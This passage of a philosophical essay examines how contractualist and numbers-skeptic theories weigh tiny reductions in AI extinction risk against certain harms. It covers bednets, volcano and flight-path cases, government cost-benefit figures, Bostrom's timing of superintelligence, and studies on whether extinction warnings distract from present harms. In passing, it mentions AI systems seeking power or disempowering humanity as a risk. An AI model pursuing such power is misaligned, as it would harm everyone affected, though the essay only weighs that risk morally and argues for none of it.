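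When the risks are independent, the number of people therefore matters to a skeptic indirectly, by raising the chance of saving someone. With 10,000 patients instead of a thousand, the medicine would be more than 99.99% likely to save somebody. Adding passengers to the ship doesn't change the chance of saving anyone, which stays at 0.001 whether there are ten people on board or ten million. If AI catastrophe resembles the ship, the huge number of people it could kill gives a skeptic no extra reason to work on preventing it.

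Moreno thinks it does. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing in a single event, and a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would shape the world for all of them together. The answer is less clear for harms that AI might cause in many separate accidents, which are more like the disease. She also accepts that a skeptic could support work on extinction risks if it had a good chance of success. She suspects that the best opportunities lie between the present and the far future. The next few centuries may contain many more people than are alive now, some of them with very strong claims, and we may still have a reasonable chance of helping them.

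Arthur might hope for a different answer from the partially aggregative theories, which let claims add up when they are comparable to the strongest competing claim. Curran argues that the citizens' claims are not comparable to the patients', using a test based on Voorhoeve's work. One person's harm is comparable to another's only if the first person may refuse to suffer it to spare the second person theirs. A person may refuse to die to save a stranger, but may not refuse to suffer a headache. In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking across a road where a car might appear and kill him. The chance is tiny and nobody else is nearby, so most people would say he must cross. A tiny risk of death therefore fails the test, as a headache does, and Curran concludes that even a hundred million such claims cannot outweigh ten patients' lives. The example is convincing for Harry alone, but if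 a hundred million people each had to take a separate one-in-two-million risk to save ten children, about fifty would die, and it is much less obvious that they should all cross.

### The claims of people who need bednets

*If Contractualism, Then AMF* applies the ex ante argument to real charities. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bednets for people at risk of malaria. Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, writing for the research organization Rethink Priorities, argue in three steps:

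1. Contractualism tells us to prevent a few grave and certain harms instead of any number of far smaller ones.
2. It should therefore also tell us to make large reductions in a few people's risk of a grave harm instead of tiny reductions in many people's risk of the same harm.
3. Giving to charities like AMF reduces some people's risk of death by much more than work against extinction reduces anyone's.

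They illustrate the second step with Amy, who has a 50% chance of dying in the next hour, and two hundred other people who each have a 1% chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Removing Amy's would prevent half an expected death, while removing the others' would prevent two. But Amy has the strongest individual claim, so we should probably help her.

Otsuka's approach suggests the opposite. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the two hundred will die is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, so a death in that group is more likely than Amy's. The case for putting Amy first therefore depends on comparing her risk with that of each named person in the group, rather than with the chance that any of them will die.

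The third step has a similar weakness. Fischer and his co-author admit that a donation to AMF is rather like handing out nets at random to people in a large region, where each person's risk may fall only a little. If the second step is right, one patient who will certainly die without a very expensive operation has a stronger claim than anyone who might receive a net. So the ex ante argument that ranks malaria nets above extinction research also ranks the operation above the nets, even if the nets would save hundreds of people.

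The case for bednets is stronger ex post. Malaria deaths are largely independent of one another, so a large distribution of nets is almost certain to save somebody, as is giving the medicine to enough patients. A donor who cares about this near-certainty has a reason to choose the nets over the ship, without having to rank the operation above the nets.

Fischer and his co-author concede that AI work would take priority if AI posed a high enough risk to people now alive and the work reduced that risk by enough. The severity of the harm matters too. They find it plausible that a person whose risk of fifty years of torture falls from 0.0002 to 0.0001 has a stronger claim than one whose risk of dying now falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Projects to prevent such extreme harms could then take priority over bednets without anyone adding up claims. They doubt that this happens often, because the probabilities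 are probably very low and contractualists need not accept every trade-off that expected value recommends. They ask how a donor who chose such a project over bednets could explain that choice to a child about to catch malaria.

### Donald and the volcano

Curran raises a serious objection to her own reasoning. In her example, a volcano above a city of ten million people has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing everyone there. The government can fund an expensive engineering project that would remove the danger, or spend the same money curing Donald, who lives far away and will otherwise die of an illness. The project would prevent 5,000 expected deaths, and most people would expect a government to carry it out. But because the citizens' risks are linked and each gains very little, both ex ante and ex post contractualism require the government to cure Donald.

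Curran admits that this conclusion would be hard to accept, and looks for differences between ordinary disasters and the catastrophes that longtermists want to prevent. She first suggests judging whole programs instead of single projects. One engineering project will probably save nobody, but a country that prepares for many floods, earthquakes and eruptions can expect to save somebody. If each project had a one-in-2,000 chance of saving a city, like the one at the volcano, 2,000 independent projects would have a 63% chance of saving at least one, and 10,000 would have a more than 99% chance. Common disasters such as floods would require far fewer projects. Projects like Arthur's, with a one-in-two-million chance of making a difference, would need to number two million to reach 63%. Nobody could fund that many, so Curran thinks this defense covers ordinary disasters but not catastrophic risks.

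She identifies two problems with it. The first is that a program with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth having, but a claim discounted by 30% is still weaker than Donald's. Partially aggregative theories could let such claims add up and outweigh his, but strict contractualists cannot combine claims. The second is that a useless project could pass if it were bundled with a useful one. A government could add a worthless sea wall to a good flood program, and the package would still pass, even if the money for the wall could have cured Donald.

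This second problem also undermines Curran's distinction, because the government could add Arthur's AI research to the flood program in the same way. The grouping looks arbitrary too. A government would always cure the patient if it considered each volcano separately, but would protect the cities if it considered all the volcanoes together, even though the choices and the people were the same.

Her other suggestion is to consider why a project is unlikely to save anyone. We know that earthquake-resistant buildings and evacuation plans work, and they save no lives in most years only because most years have no disaster. The longer they are in place, the more likely they are to be needed. But we can't reliably influence the far future, and waiting longer doesn't make us more effective. On this account, a contractualist can support measures that reliably deal with dangers that will probably arise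 at some point.

The contrast is reasonable, but Arthur's research falls on the same side of it as the engineering project at the volcano. The research halves the risk, which is impressive for any safety measure, and it will probably save nobody mainly because the catastrophe is so unlikely. Curran could reply that a danger confined to the citizens' lifetimes leaves less time for the research to prove useful, but the same may be true of a dam or a drainage tunnel that lasts fifty years.

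A skeptic could also justify protecting the city with an argument that Francis credits to Otsuka. Everyone might agree in advance to a policy of preventing the most expected deaths, as Taurek's islanders could agree to send the rescue ship to the larger group. If each of the 10,000,001 people were equally likely to be Donald, each would have a one-in-ten-million chance of needing his treatment and about a one-in-2,000 chance of dying in an eruption, so they would all choose the engineering project. But people who did not know whether they would be one of Arthur's patients or one of the citizens would also choose the AI research, since it would improve their chances of survival five times as much as the treatment would. A government that used this argument to justify protecting the city would therefore have to give up Curran's conclusion about AI, at least for money that belongs to everyone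 concerned.

### Discounting before or after comparing

The partially aggregative theories must discount a risky claim for the chance that the harm will not happen, and decide whether it is serious enough to count against the strongest competing claim. Curran discounts first, so each citizen's claim is almost nothing when she compares it with a patient's. Kacper Kowalczyk pointed out to her that the order could be reversed. The citizens' claims would then count, because death is comparable to death. After discounting, they would add up to fifty deaths against ten, so Arthur should fund the research.

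Curran answers with an example about air travel. A new flight path would save many passengers a lot of time but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk of being killed by a falling plane. Most people would allow it. If we compare before discounting, though, we have to weigh the passengers' time against a death. Their claims are then too trivial to count, so nobody could ever open the route, however small the risk. Applied consistently, this rule would forbid much of ordinary life.

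Francis avoids this by distinguishing different respects in which a claim can be strong. The size of the possible harm determines whether a claim may count at all. The size multiplied by its probability determines how much the claim weighs and whether it can stop weaker claims from counting. On this view, the islander's claim counts because he might die, but the chance is too small for his claim to stop the passengers' claims from counting, and their saved time can outweigh it. The citizens' claims also count because they too might die, and together those claims outweigh the patients'. So Arthur can fund the research without having to ban the flight path.

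Francis also argues that it should not matter whether risks are linked. Suppose a one-in-10,000 event would kill all eight million New Yorkers, and a rescuer can either remove that risk or save a hundred Texans who will otherwise certainly die. The argument goes like this:

1. If a lottery were certain to kill eight hundred of the New Yorkers, we should save them instead of one Californian. Each New Yorker's one-in-10,000 risk must therefore count against a certain death.
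2. The strength of a person's claim cannot depend on how many other people are at risk alongside them.
3. So each New Yorker's claim would count just as much if that person faced the risk alone.
4. It must also count just as much if all eight million will live or die together.
5. Their claims then amount to 8,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800 deaths, and the rescuer should protect New York.

This is awkward for anyone who refuses to add up headaches because persons are separate. A passenger on Moreno's ship gains the same chance of survival as a patient with the disease. If the patient's claim is stronger only because other patients' fates are independent of hers, its strength depends on facts about other people, which the appeal to separate persons was supposed to rule out. Otsuka would answer that the victims will be real people even though nobody can name them yet. Francis replies that we can check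 every New Yorker and find nobody who faces more than a one-in-10,000 risk.

The argument has less force against Taurek, who would not accept that eight hundred lives must come before one. Steuwer also rejects that step, but because he thinks it may be defensible to save the one known victim when the lottery is truly random. Francis's own theory also has an unwelcome result. It implies that if one Californian chosen at random will die unless we intervene, enough migraines in Texas can outweigh that death, because each Californian's risk is tiny.

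Francis tries to make this easier to accept with the example of the screens on the backs of airplane seats. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, and in-flight entertainment makes up between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems kills about 100 to 330 people a year. Few people think we must stop making them. Many more would object if the factories leaked a chemical certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy. The example suggests that we judge random victims differently from known ones, although most passengers have never thought about the pollution and might change their minds if they did.

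### A conflict with no agreed loser

Curran does not claim to have refuted longtermism. The argument gives people who are confident that no number of late passengers can outweigh a life a reason to doubt that vast numbers of tiny chances can create a duty to fund AI research. But anyone confident that we should protect a city from a volcano, or a country from an AI catastrophe, can conclude instead that something is wrong with refusing to add up claims. This second conclusion gains support from the fact that the refusal seems to rule out ordinary disaster planning as well as more speculative projects.

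She still finds both convictions attractive, that a plausible moral theory should not make us let the man on the track die and that it should at least permit us to work on catastrophic risks and natural disasters. She suggests that perhaps no theory can consistently do both.

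## AI risk counted only by people now alive

If we leave out later generations, about eight billion people have a stake in preventing an AI catastrophe. How a numbers skeptic judges their claims depends mainly on how much someone can lower the risk. Arthur's research would lower each citizen's risk of death by five in ten million. A government's policy, or an AI company's decision about when to release a system, might change everyone's risk by thousands of times that amount.

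### Three cuts in the same risk

Suppose AI might kill everyone now alive, all at once. A funder can either lower the chance of this or save ten patients who would otherwise certainly die. The table compares three sizes of reduction in that chance.

| | One in a million | One in a thousand | One in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths prevented among 8 billion people | 8,000 | 8 million | 80 million |
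| Each person's gain in chance of survival | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Strength of a patient's claim relative to another person's | 1 million times | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| Add up the deaths (Parfit) | Lower the risk | Lower the risk | Lower the risk |
| Numbers create no duty (Taurek, Munoz-Dardé) | Either | Either | Either |
| Compare claims one against one (Scanlon) | Save the patients | Save the patients | Save the patients |
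| Discount claims for probability, then add up the serious ones (Voorhoeve, as Curran applies the theory) | Save the patients | Unclear | Probably lower the risk |
| Decide which harms are serious, then discount and add (Francis) | Lower the risk | Lower the risk | Lower the risk |
| Patients' chance in a lottery weighted by strength of claims | 1 in 801 | About 1 in 800,000 | About 1 in 8 million |

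The tie-breaking argument does not help the eight billion, because none of them individually has a claim equal to a patient's. The "unclear" entry comes from Curran's test, which asks whether a person may refuse to run a given risk to save a stranger's life. Most people would say that a person must accept a one-in-a-million risk but may refuse a one-in-a-hundred risk. One in a thousand falls in between. If the eight billion's claims are serious enough to count, together they easily outweigh ten lives.

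Suppose that the world contains 8,000 people instead of eight billion. Every figure for expected deaths becomes a million times smaller, but each person's gain in chance of survival stays the same. The chance that the funder saves anybody at all also stays the same, as on Moreno's ship. A strict skeptic therefore has no more reason to protect eight billion people than to protect 8,000. But each person's claim is ten thousand times as strong in the last column as in the first, and a skeptic who compares claims has to take that difference seriously.

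The size of the cut in AI risk can change the verdict when the alternative is less certain to save a life than an operation is. Suppose the money would otherwise buy a medicine that lowers each recipient's risk of death by one in a thousand. A one-in-a-million cut in AI risk gives each person a much weaker claim than a recipient of the medicine has, but a one-in-a-hundred cut gives each person a claim ten times as strong. Someone who judges by individual prospects should pay for the larger cut, even if the medicine would reach a very large number of people.

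### One donation, a national budget and a launch

A typical donor's gift lowers the risk by far less than one in a million. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures for AI imply that $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. With eight billion people at risk, that prevents 0.008 expected deaths, while they estimate that $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025 lives. On these figures, even a donor who adds up the risk to every living person should buy the nets.

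Those figures assume a 0.1% risk of catastrophe within a century, and many researchers think the risk is much higher. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. With a 5% risk and the same assumption about what money can achieve, $100 would prevent 0.4 expected deaths, sixteen times as many as the nets. That figure is probably too high, because an AI takeover that permanently disempowered humanity would count as an existential catastrophe but might not kill everyone.

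Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts one of the main arguments for high estimates of AI risk. Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to seek power because it is useful for achieving many goals. But money is useful for many goals too, and few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. Thorstad argues that researchers still need to show that AI systems would want power badly enough to disempower humanity for it. The size of the risk matters to skeptics as well as to people who count deaths, because nobody can lower a risk by more than its full size. If the risk is one in 10,000, removing it improves each person's chance of survival by only one in 10,000.

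A large government program might cut the risk by one in a thousand. An AI company about to launch a dangerous system could cut it by more, since not launching would avoid all the risk from that system. The company's choice also differs in kind from the donor's, because the donor decides whom to rescue from existing dangers, while the company would be creating a danger for people who had not agreed to it. If the company would lose only profits by waiting, no patient has a competing claim.

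Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide to tolerable risk. He puts its rate at about one serious accident per ten million flights and treats that as a very crude upper limit for AI that could threaten the species. He supports a strict standard by comparing the seven astronauts who died on the space shuttle *Challenger* with the eight billion people whom AI might kill. A skeptic can accept the limit without the comparison, because a passenger can demand a safe plane for her own sake, and her demand is no weaker if the plane is nearly empty.

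### A catastrophe would kill the patients too

If the funder pays for the ten operations and an AI catastrophe causes human extinction five years later, the patients die with everyone else. A future without the catastrophe is therefore better for nearly everyone alive and worse for almost no one. Taurek can prefer that future without adding up any losses, for the same reason that he would save David along with the five if there were enough of the drug.

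But preferring that future does not settle who should sacrifice for it. The patients will die this year without their operations, so research that prevents a catastrophe in 2035 does not help them. If the money for their treatment goes to the research instead, they die and other people become slightly more likely to survive. Preventing extinction can therefore be an improvement for all even though paying for prevention is still a conflict case.

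The danger from AI slightly weakens the patients' claims, because it makes their treatment less valuable to them. If they face a 10% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe soon after their operations, treating all ten gives an average of nine lasting rescues. Their claims are still far stronger than a claim based on a one-in-a-million change. The danger would matter much more if catastrophe were nearly certain and imminent, since an operation would then give each patient only a little more time.

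The conflict disappears if everyone who pays for prevention gains more than they give up and nobody goes without treatment because of it. A person might happily give up a vacation for a noticeably better chance of surviving the next decade. Many governments already try to measure how much such a chance is worth to people.

### What people would pay for their own safety

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They consider nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They calculate from Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within a decade, roughly ten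 times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including vaccine development, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect these measures to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Their calculation then has four steps:

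1. If a catastrophe kills at least five billion of fewer than nine billion people, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
2. With 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 American lives on average.
3. The Department of Transportation's lowest value for a "statistical life" is $7 million, so these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. (The department works this value out from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death.)
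4. If the benefits come only after ten years and lose 7% of their value for each year of waiting, they are worth $646 billion today.

The benefits therefore exceed the costs, even if only Americans already alive are counted. They would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, and those years are worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, and with less cautious values for lives and for waiting, the benefits come to more than twenty times the costs.

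This calculation adds up lives, which a numbers skeptic may want to reject, but it can also be done per person by dividing the totals by 330 million. Even on the cautious figures, the average American would pay about $1,200 over the decade and receive protection worth about $1,600 to people now alive. Anyone who would make this purchase for herself can support the program without believing that many deaths are worse than one.

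Some people would lose even if the average person gained. A person with little money may need the $1,200 more than a small gain in safety, and someone already dying would gain almost nothing. The government could ask such people to pay less, but it would also have to avoid funding the program by cutting medical care. If it closed a hospital ward to do so, the patients there could object just as Arthur's patients could.

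At most $10 billion of the $400 billion would go toward reducing AI risk, and Shulman and Thornley do not say how much of the total reduction in risk that money would provide. By their method, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. That is a small reduction if the risk is as high as Ord thinks, but they acknowledge that the AI estimates are the most speculative of the three.

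Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't make a program the best way to save lives. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion program would prevent at least five million expected deaths worldwide (0.001 × 5 billion), at a cost of at most $80,000 each. Bed nets save a life for $4,000, by Greaves and MacAskill's figures. Nobody could spend $400 billion on nets at that price, but a funder who wanted only to prevent the most deaths among people now alive would buy all the useful nets first. Shulman and Thornley instead compare their program with transportation and environmental rules, many of which save American lives at a higher cost.

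Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone by considering one typical person. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than a year of average income. Jones then asks how much of that risk money could remove. In his simplest estimate, the share of income worth spending on safety, relative to the share left for consumption, is

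0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

The first 0.01 assumes that spending 1% more on safety lowers the risk by 0.01% of its size. The second is the 1% risk, and 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. So it could be worth spending about 1.8% of national income on AI safety each year, without counting future generations. Spending at least 1% is justified in most of the scenarios Jones considers. If the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount to spend is zero.

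Jones asks what a person should pay for her own survival, so a skeptic can accept the reasoning more easily than a calculation of total deaths. This approach also naturally limits spending to prevent catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley warn that policies treating the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad could require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as paying researchers not to develop technologies that are only slightly dangerous. Voters who care mostly about their own lives and their children's would not accept such sacrifices.

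### When delay also costs lives

Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, and that an AI far more capable than humans might cure most of the diseases that kill them. Someone who considers only people now alive must therefore count the deaths that delaying such an AI would allow as well as those the delay might prevent.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If AI medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might have 1,400. Launching raises life expectancy if

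(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the probability that AI kills everyone. The inequality holds as long as *x* is below about 97%. Most of this extraordinary tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If people could expect to live 60 more years instead, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% is the point where average life expectancy breaks even, not a risk Bostrom recommends taking. Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the expected share of people who die. Because the test uses an average, a launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass, with an average of 56 years. If nobody knew who would survive, the launch might be justifiable ex ante to anyone who valued every additional year equally, but ex post, the nearly eight billion people killed would have a complaint.

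The more realistic question is how long to wait for AI to become safer. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone and that a year of safety work would lower this to 18%. Waiting would prevent about 160 million expected deaths (0.02 × 8 billion). But about 62 million people would die of ordinary causes during the year. If a successful launch would immediately prevent all these deaths, launching now would prevent about 50 million of them on average (0.8 × 62 million). This is fewer than waiting would prevent, so counting deaths favors waiting.

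By Bostrom's simplest formula, the best wait in this case is only about eight months. The formula uses a one-in-40 annual chance of death for everyone, which means 200 million deaths in the first year instead of 62 million. That fits a life expectancy of 40 years, but it overstates the number of deaths during a short delay, because most people now alive are too young to be likely to die soon. With 200 million deaths, waiting for a year loses about as many lives as it saves. Bostrom's estimates of short waiting times result partly from this simplification and partly from other assumptions.

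Launching now gives someone who will die this year without new medicine up to an 80% chance of survival. Waiting raises everyone else's chance by two percentage points. The dying person's claim is therefore up to forty times as strong as any one of theirs. A skeptic who compares claims one against one and always puts the strongest first seems to have to favor launching, even though that would cause more deaths on average.

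A skeptic can resist this by distinguishing between rescuing people and endangering them, since launching superintelligence would expose healthy people to a new danger so that sick people might be cured. Most people accept limits on what anyone may do to some people for the sake of others, and Taurek himself condemns taking David's drug by force. Bostrom compares the launch to risky heart surgery, but heart patients normally consent to surgery, and most people have never agreed to a launch.

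Bostrom recognizes that people's interests conflict, because the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch than the young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to whoever is worst off would therefore favor moving faster. Bostrom rejects the suggestion that life beyond about seventy adds little value, because people with advanced medicine might stay healthy well past that age. Accepting that suggestion would favor a longer wait.

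Taking his models together, Bostrom favors developing AI quickly, perhaps with a pause of a few months or years just before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system. A company ahead of its competitors could use its lead for extra safety work, and this pause would end automatically once a competitor caught up. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programs, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

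In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic called the paper's calculation nearly irrelevant to policy but expected people to quote it in favor of acceleration. One respondent conceded that considering only existing people may not be the correct approach, but defended studying one part of a complicated moral question at a time. Not everyone approaching old age thinks a faster launch would save them. Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, calls accelerating AI under present circumstances "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*.

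Economists have also reached more cautious conclusions. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that a planner acting for humankind would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop AI if the risk could not be eliminated. Their result changes if extra consumption can improve people's lives without limit. Bostrom's argument relies more on longer lives, and Jones reports finding in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what successful AI would give people.

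### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other harms?

Other critics object to the growing focus on AI catastrophe among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, these critics say the preoccupation distracts society from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and violations of privacy and labor rights. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports similar complaints from the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell. Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who are themselves investing heavily in AI.

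The complaint that AI risk distracts from present harms does not depend on counting future generations. A government official could neglect biased hiring software because of a danger to eight billion living people as easily as because of a danger to a quadrillion possible ones. Counting only people now alive therefore does not answer these critics, though it removes the numbers that make every present harm look negligible.

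Swoboda and colleagues examine the complaint's factual claims that warnings about extinction increase investment in AI and let technology executives dominate policy debates, leaving less attention for current harms. They find no evidence that the warnings increase investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the money and the warnings. Even if the warnings did attract investment, some of it could go toward fixing current problems. Academics and civil society groups have joined executives in issuing the warnings.

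Price answers a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday". He thinks regulators should deal with both present and future risks, since decisions about today's systems may limit what anyone can do later. He also argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention. This second argument justifies some investigation of a danger, but it isn't enough to determine how a funder should divide a fixed budget.

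Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI reduce public concern about its present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how serious they would be.

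The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment. Participants generally considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

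Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence that a few headlines do not push present harms out of people's minds. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating it as a refutation of the distraction claim, because the study did not measure budgets, lawmakers' time or researchers' careers, where a conflict is more likely. People can worry about more than one thing at once, but a foundation cannot give the same money to two projects.

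Advocates who want public support may have little reason to talk only about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have not produced sustained public engagement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

Some of the dispute is also about what AI will do. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk. Guests who disagreed about extinction mostly differed in their forecasts or their beliefs about causes. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about how quickly AI will advance and whether people could recover from failures. Better evidence might narrow such disagreements, but it would not settle how a funder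 should weigh a small chance of extinction against a certain harm to someone else, a choice podcast guests seldom have to make.

### Harms that are not deaths

Many of the present harms in this dispute are losses other than death, such as losing a job to automation or being refused a loan by a biased program. The arguments about David and the five do not settle how to compare these losses with a risk of extinction, because everyone in the drug case stands to lose the same thing, their life.

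Jones's figure allows a rough comparison of individuals' claims. If avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to someone, a one-in-a-thousand reduction is worth about $10,000 and a one-in-a-million reduction about $10. Losing a job is usually much worse than losing $10. A skeptic who compares one person with another would therefore help a worker facing job loss before funding a one-in-a-million cut in AI risk, even though that cut would prevent 8,000 expected deaths. If the cut were one in a hundred, the skeptic would probably fund it first.

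Refusing to add up harms also weakens some arguments for putting present problems first. If misinformation slightly harms a billion people, someone who strictly refuses to add up harms cannot say that together they outweigh one serious loss. Critics who stress how many people current AI systems affect are also counting people, so they would have to explain why their total matters when the expected deaths from a catastrophe do not.

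They have a better argument when someone has wronged the people harmed. A company whose hiring program discriminates against disabled applicants owes those applicants a remedy, much as Taurek's drug owner would owe the dose to someone who had a contract for it. The company cannot excuse itself by saying that the same money would prevent more expected deaths if spent on safety research.
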